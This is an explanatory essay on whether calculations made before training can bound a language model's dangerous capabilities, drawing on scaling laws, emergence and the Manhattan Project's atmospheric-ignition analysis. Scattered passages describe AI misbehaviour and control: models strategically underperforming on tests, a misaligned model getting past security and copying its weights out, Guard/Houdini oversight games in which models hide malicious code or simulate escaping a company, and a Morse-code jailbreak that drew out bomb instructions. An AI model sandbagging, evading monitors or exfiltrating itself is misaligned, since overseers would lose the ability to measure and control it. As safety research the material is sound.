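# Can bounding calculations rule out dangerous capabilities before a model is trained?

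## What a calculation made before training would have to show

In AI safety, a bounding calculation is an argument, based on facts known before training, that a model's ability cannot exceed a stated level. Developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model and learn what it can do mostly by testing it afterwards. A bounding calculation would use the size of the planned run, the data and the design of the network to show before training that the finished model must lack some dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm through misuse or through the model's own actions.

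Suppose a developer has chosen a computing budget, a dataset and a network design, and must judge before training whether the resulting model could help a novice make a pathogen. Sixteen companies accepted roughly this duty at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, when they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a company already has much of the relevant information by then: the expected number of arithmetic operations, the make-up of the dataset (including whether it contains biological sequences) and its own forecast of the model's capability. A California bill that *Safety Cases* (2024) discusses went further and called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities".

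OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends this demand to training runs. It would make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A bounding calculation would be part of the safety case's inability argument, the argument that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried or someone asked it to.

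### What the developer knows, and when

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. They first collect and clean the data, then begin pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

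The model's loss is its average error on this task. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual network designs, a developer can estimate it in advance at about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A network of 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

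Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers refine it by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and release it. During use, the model performs further operations for each answer (inference compute), often by writing out intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought).

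These stages differ in how much anyone can know beforehand. The network design, pretraining data and pretraining compute are fixed before the run. Post-training is less predictable, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and they can resume months later. If they publish the weights, or someone steals them, other people can post-train the model too, and they may need little data to do it. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. That stronger model might not exist yet when the developer does the calculation. Nobody fixes in advance which tools future users will attach or how much inference compute they will pay for.

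The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 for several years of their models show how much this looseness matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays his comparison of two pairs of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A developer could therefore have bounded GPT-4o's loss perfectly and still learned nothing about the gap in capability between it and o1.

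### The argument in four steps

Whatever its subject, a bounding calculation that excludes a harm has the same form.

1. The developer states the known inputs. These include the training compute, the dataset and the network design, and also any limits that will really hold on post-training, tools and inference compute.
2. From these inputs the developer derives an upper bound on capability, *U*, a level of ability that the planned model cannot exceed if the assumptions hold.
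3. A separate argument, about the harm and not about the model, yields a minimum requirement, *R*: the least ability, compute or knowledge without which nobody could cause it.
4. The developer compares the two. The distance *R* − *U* is the margin, and it has to be large enough to absorb the errors in both numbers.

A harm cannot happen if it requires an ability of at least *R* and the model's true ability is at most *U*, where *U* < *R*. In practice both numbers are estimates. If *U* could be too low by as much as *a*, and *R* too high by as much as *b*, then the margin *R* − *U* must exceed *a* + *b* to rule out the harm.

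The argument needs both of the middle steps. If a calculation established that the planned model could not surpass a good undergraduate in biology, it would still not answer the developer's question, because a good undergraduate's help may be all that a determined novice lacks. And if biologists established exactly which laboratory skills a novice would have to get from a model, the developer would still need an upper bound to know whether the planned model would supply them.

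In the pathogen case, the minimum requirement may be the harder number to find. It covers only what the model must contribute, so it falls as the novice's own education, equipment and reading improve. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those companies had finished models to test, but a calculation made before training would have to rule out such help with less evidence.

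The two numbers must also be on the same scale. Calculations from compute tend to produce a predicted loss, while descriptions of a harm list tasks, such as working out why a cell culture died. Converting one into the other requires further assumptions.

### Which way the inequality points

To rule out a capability, a calculation must estimate how much compute the capability *requires*. An estimate of how much would *suffice* looks very similar but can't rule anything out. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a well-known estimate of the second kind, the Direct Approach of Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. The idea is that the lower a model's loss, the longer a judge must read to tell its text from a human's. With a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute), one can then calculate how much compute would be enough for the model's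 text to pass for human over the length of a scientific paper. Liu estimates that a GPT scaled up to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

Nobody can spend 200 years of global GDP, but that figure does not rule out the harm, because it covers only one route, imitation by pretraining on a larger and larger scale. Other routes may cost less. If an amount of compute *S* is enough for a harm, the minimum requirement is at most *S* and could be much lower, so a planned run smaller than *S* may still be enough.

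An estimate of the resources sufficient to cause a harm can give reason for concern when a planned run exceeds it, but it cannot show that a smaller run is safe. Showing that takes an argument that *every* route to the harm requires at least *R*, including routes nobody has tried.

### Theorems, trends and thresholds

Numbers that people offer as limits on AI models come from quite different places, and what would count against them differs accordingly.

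Some bounding calculations rest on a theorem. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a typical one about decoder-only transformers, the family to which most language models belong, provided that they meet a technical condition called compactness. If such a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model gets wrong. This holds for every model in the class, however long it is trained, so only a mistake in the proof could overturn it. A critic of a safety argument built on a theorem would therefore ask whether the planned system still belongs to the class once it has tools and a chain of thought, and whether the conclusion bears on the harm in question. This theorem's conclusion does not, because a model that errs on some sequence could still help with a pathogen.

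An extrapolated trend extends a line through past models to the next one, so a single model that lands well off the line can refute it. This happened to a prominent trend in 2026. OpenAI had released the log-perplexity (the loss) of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected a year's progress to take a year, when it then took around seven weeks. The break refutes the forecast that a planner would have drawn from the line, but it does not by itself refute a scaling law, because the line tracked loss against time rather than compute.

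A policy threshold is a number that a government or company picks to trigger a duty. Belfield describes compute thresholds in regulation as a proxy for deciding which models deserve additional scrutiny. A threshold is not a claim about what the models below it can do, so evidence can't refute it but can show that it is poorly placed. The AI developer Cohere, which has a commercial interest in the matter, objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* that data quality, later optimisation and network architecture all affect capability without showing up in training compute. Later evidence supports the objection. According to a Chinese trade-press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of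 them far less. A US executive order of 2023 had set its reporting duty at that figure, and anyone who treated it as a line between harmless and dangerous models would have classed most of that year's Claude models as harmless.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure and to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He extrapolates from recent progress to expect "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He is using a trend to support a threshold, and he gives no minimum requirement for any particular harm. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into many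 more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a common limit in that unit would bind the two companies at different points. The proposal may still work as a way to slow development, but the developer in the pathogen example could not use it to conclude that a model within the limit is harmless.

### What a test of the finished model can establish

The obvious alternative is to train the model and test it. If the model completes a task, the tester knows it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that one combination of prompts, tools and fine-tuning did not work. Searching for a better combination is called elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to tell when the search is complete.

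*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo's results changed on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. A project called Naptime then gave it better supporting software without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The original 5% was a correct lower bound on what the model could do, but far too low an estimate of the most it could do.

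Other sources report similar results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between model versions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) observes that an outsider with more compute or better tools can elicit more from a model than its developer did, and that models sometimes strategically underperform on tests.

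In the notation above, a test yields a lower bound, *L* ≤ *A*, whereas excluding a harm requires an upper bound, *A* ≤ *U*. More testing can raise *L* but cannot establish *U*. A bound computed from what goes into a model could do so, because it would cover every prompt, including untried ones. It would also have to cover methods of post-training and tool use that nobody has invented yet.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. If evaluators are consistently better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance because they can fine-tune it and use versions without safety training, then their failure is some evidence that a weaker attacker would fail too. For the risk that a novice uses a model to make a pathogen, such tests may be a more realistic source of reassurance than any calculation, as long as nobody leaks the weights to somebody more skilled. The exception does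 not cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because the model may be better at using its abilities than evaluators are at finding them. Such harm could also be under way before the tests begin. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control, for example if it got past the company's security and copied its weights to an outside server.

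## The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

The best-known attempt to rule out a catastrophe by calculation comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would heat the neighbouring air and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely. Writers on AI risk often cite the case as a model because physicists correctly worked out from theory that the atmosphere would not ignite.

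Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe the sequence of events in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, the leading expert on how hot gases lose energy as light. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first test would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure, but nobody had measured the central quantity, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The test, code-named Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. The detailed argument that people now cite is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after Trinity.

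### Energy gained against energy lost

Burning spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures.

They began with the gain. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically and must collide hard to fuse. The outcome most likely to keep a chain going is a magnesium nucleus plus an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus is then

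G(T) = ½ · n · ⟨σv⟩ · Q

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, *v* is the relative speed of two nuclei and *Q* is the 17.7 MeV. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets denote an average over the speeds at temperature *T*, and the factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody knew σ, so the three physicists set it equal to the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which assumes that any two nuclei that touch will fuse. The gain is then 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, with *T* also in MeV (1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees). In a second version, they let σ fall at low energies, as quantum theory predicts.

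The loss depends on the electrons. Hot nuclei share energy quickly among themselves and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. When nuclei deflect the electrons, the electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as they received it, which gave the loss rate, *L*(*T*). They also considered a heated region too large for the X-rays to escape. Such a region would have to fill with radiation, and fusion would supply far too little energy to fill it.

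They called the ratio *L*/*G* the safety factor. Ignition would require it to fall below 1 at some temperature. It is in the thousands at low temperatures, but it shrinks as the air gets hotter and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, at around 10 MeV. At that temperature, fusion would yield about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, and radiation would remove about 2.1.

A safety factor of 1.6 is small, but the argument did not depend on it alone. Where the physics was uncertain, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" makes the assumption that favours ignition. It credits every reaction with the full 17.7 MeV, although other outcomes release less, and leaves out possible losses that could not be established. It also shows that no bomb then planned could heat enough air to near 10 MeV. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a fireball with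 a much smaller radius would lose the energy it needed. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, and the paper estimates that at most 1% would. In a fireball of that size, the escaping light would also collide with hot electrons and carry off extra energy, increasing the loss where the margin was smallest.

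This closely fits the four-step form of a bounding calculation. The gain *G* corresponds to the upper bound *U*, and the loss *L*, measured in the same unit, corresponds to the minimum requirement *R* that the gain would have to reach. The authors deliberately overstated *G* and understated *L*, so they had reason to expect the true margin to be wider than the calculated one.

Later measurements confirmed the calculation's conclusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure these reactions, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the geometrical assumption implied. They add that explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, and that the danger point is tens of thousands of times higher.

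However, the bound depended on the device. LA-602 said that bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" might reach the dangerous temperatures, and concern about ignition returned with underwater tests and with hydrogen bombs a thousand times as powerful as Trinity. Konopinski and his colleagues conceded that a more complicated form of burning remained a distant possibility, and they asked for further work, citing "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

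### Compton's "three in a million"

LA-602 gives no probability of ignition. The number usually quoted comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes this alongside Bethe's flat denial from 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

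AI Impacts, a research group, thinks Compton probably did set such a limit, because he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it. His silence is some evidence that he had a threshold in mind, but much weaker evidence that anyone calculated a probability to compare with it, since comparing two energy rates does not produce a probability. According to the magazine Nautilus, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's original figures.

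The number has also changed in the retelling. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and puts the figure at three in a hundred thousand, 90 times the Guardian's. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) adds a scene in which Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) points out that this conversation never happened; Nolan chose Einstein because everyone knows who he is.

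### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, Los Alamos badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. It tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers had predicted a yield equivalent to 6 or 7 million tons of TNT, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 million. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

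The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily, but supposedly overlooked that fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as its main example of a model that was too narrow, and says that lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

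That explanation is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists understood lithium-7 poorly at the time. One of the first papers on the reaction appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate of the tritium-producing cross section covered only one part of the process and was less than a sixth of the one Los Alamos reached that July. But when Bates, Chadwick and their colleagues at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. The Livermore laboratory ran an independent check at their request and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other deficiency, perhaps in the equations that describe how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

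If lithium-7 had caused the Bravo error, the lesson would have been to look harder for missing reactions. The corrected account is less comforting, because expert physicists were off by a factor of more than two in a calculation with obvious stakes, and seventy years later their successors still cannot say which part was wrong. An error of that size in LA-602's energy balance would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6. The two calculations are slightly different cases, however, because Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate figure they could get, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately chosen assumptions that favoured ignition and had other arguments to fall back on.

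### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk *if the report's argument is sound*. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Suppose that the calculated risk, P(X|A), is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the chance that it is flawed is only one in a thousand, and even if it is flawed the catastrophe remains unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

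P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. It would be almost the same even if the catastrophe had been reported as impossible, with P(X|A) = 0.

Such arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. The error can be in the calculation, in the model of the particular case or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on a flawed theory, because nobody yet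 knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, one analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the risk it estimated. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the earth, but nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw did no harm in this case.

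Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is almost zero, extra uncertainty almost always raises the estimate rather than lowering it, because practically any alternative is higher. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that nobody has much idea what value to give P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It was plausibly tiny for nitrogen in the air, but it might not be for a bounding calculation about an AI model. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of an argument that a planned model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and thinks there would be a 10% chance of serious harm if the argument failed. The risk is then at least one in a thousand, however small the calculated risk.

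A second, independent argument would lower that figure, but refining the calculation would not. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge and so people would already have seen signs of them in nature, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense old stars ruled out a rapid destruction of the earth. The separate arguments in LA-602 support one another in a similar way, but they rely on much of the same nuclear physics and so could fail together.

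### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, called on AI companies to repeat for their own technology the calculation that Compton had described. He said they should calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. He said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

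The paper that he wrote with three of his students is narrower. Engels and colleagues studied whether a weaker, trusted AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and the Guard tries to spot it. In another, a judge listens to two debaters and must pick the correct side. The third is the party game Mafia, and the fourth is a simulated escape from an AI company, with another model deciding what happens.

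From the results they gave each model two ratings of the kind used in chess, *E_G* for its play as Guard and *E_H* for its play as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used the lines to estimate how often a chain of supervision would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. For a final model 400 points above the first Guard, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape.

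The last two figures imply failure about 90% of the time, the same as Tegmark's public number, but the paper does not present them as the Compton constant, a use it reserves for results from more realistic settings. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that each link succeeds or fails independently. The models cheated because a prompt told them to, and a model with aims of its own may behave differently. Even the best result is weak, because a judge who guesses at random wins half the debates. Konopinski and his colleagues chose each uncertain assumption so that the error would fall on one known side, but the researchers here did not. Their figures are therefore estimates and not bounds, since the true success rates could be higher or lower.

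AI Impacts raises a more basic objection, that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating such a risk and no theory of intelligence as well founded as nuclear physics. The spread of expert opinion supports this. Bethe and Compton disagreed over whether the chance of ignition was zero or nearly three in a million, whereas the estimates AI Impacts collected for the chance of AI catastrophe range from about 1% to near certainty.

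Tegmark's demand could still do some good, since a company that has to publish a number also has to reveal its assumptions. But the Los Alamos calculation had advantages that a company could not reproduce with more effort. Because energy is conserved, the physicists could count everything that mattered as either an energy gain or an energy loss and compare the two. They did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they could use the size of the nucleus to set an upper limit. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how much ability a unit of training compute can produce. Developers rely instead on fitted trends, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". People also keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after it is trained, while the properties of nitrogen did not change after the calculation.

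## From training compute to predicted capability

Developers who forecast a model's capabilities from its training compute usually work in two steps. They predict the model's loss with a scaling law fitted to smaller runs, then estimate how well a model with that loss will do on particular tasks. The first step can be very accurate, but a bounding calculation also needs the second, which has been much less consistently accurate.

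### Predicting the loss

For *N* weights and *D* tokens, the rule of six operations per weight per token is

C ≈ 6ND

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP. The estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who counted the operations in a transformer and left out some minor ones.

The usual formula for the loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022):

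L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the predicted loss. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited data. Hoffmann and his colleagues estimated the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from more than 400 training runs.

They then used what they had learned to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the first formula it cost about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later calculated from the same data, its predicted loss is

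L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752
≈ 1.97

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The same sum for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, gives 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.00. Gopher used roughly the same compute, but it was too large for that amount of compute and was trained on too little data.

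The predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 0.026. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. An error of a few hundredths in a predicted loss can therefore hide a difference in ability that users would notice.

### How researchers revised the law

In 2020, Kaplan and McCandlish found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute increase, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

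Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they could have. Many of its models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights.

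Besiroglu and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found a flaw in the new law. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, and Hoffmann's constants fitted them badly. The original team had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made its fitting program stop too early, and had then rounded the results in the paper. The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the original paper.

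The corrected constants support the advice, which has lasted because the best ratio of tokens to weights barely depends on the training budget, C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where α and β are almost equal. With the corrected constants, a budget a hundred times larger changes the best ratio by only about 11%. Many developers now deliberately exceed this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

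This history is less reassuring for someone seeking a bound. Anyone who had taken Gopher's performance as the best possible with its compute budget would have been proved wrong within months, without any new hardware. The choice of constants also affects the prediction. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 rather than 1.97, a difference twice as large as the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. *E*, which looks like a lower limit on any model's loss, rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when other researchers reanalysed the same runs.

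Scaling laws vary in how far they can extrapolate beyond their data. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions, using budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and then trained five more models with up to 113 times that compute. The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on language models across a fiftyfold gap in compute and found that its predictions got worse as the gap widened. Even a 1% error would be 0.02 on Chinchilla's loss, which is most of the difference between Chinchilla's loss and Gopher's.

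### From loss to a task

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model's loss can improve without the model getting better at a given task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA models did so only at 10²³ FLOP.

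One of their examples shows that an argument from inability can fail even when experts have a sensible structural explanation for the inability. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and they proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Google's PaLM then beat chance without any such change, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much compute.

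Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come mostly from the way people score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and that an answer of *n* digits counts only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the score is

score ≈ pⁿ

For five digits, the score is 3% when *p* is 0.5, 33% when *p* is 0.8 and 77% when *p* is 0.95, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap on whole sums. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct sums, the curve became smooth, and when they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found over 92% of the emergent abilities that people had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, under one of two all-or-nothing scoring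 rules.

This explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to rise only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition and differed only in their random starting conditions. When tested on longer numbers, they fell into two groups, even on a continuous measure. A developer who knew the exact size and training compute of such a run could not have predicted which group the model would join.

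The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one measure and gradually under another. For a safety calculation, the right measure depends on how the harm occurs. If making a pathogen takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the work, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of success from about 1% to 36%. The sharp curve is the relevant one here, even if the scoring rule completely explains it. Schaeffer's argument suggests that this rise could be predicted by measuring the reliability of single steps in smaller models. But the prediction would also require knowing how many steps there are and whether mistakes are independent, and it would have to account for the fact that people who notice a mistake can often repeat the step.

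Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from compute because they also depend on how a model rates the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five families of models and twelve tests. On one science test, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the score compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and fell again when the result was converted into right or wrong. A model may grow more confident in the correct answer and even more confident in a wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict both.

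Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no pattern. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular path in another, even though the two studies used some of the same data.

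Part of this disorder comes from comparing models trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if the network design changes. That helps a developer who is scaling up a fixed recipe, but developers regularly change their data, often to strengthen a particular skill.

### Predicting scores, agents and time horizons

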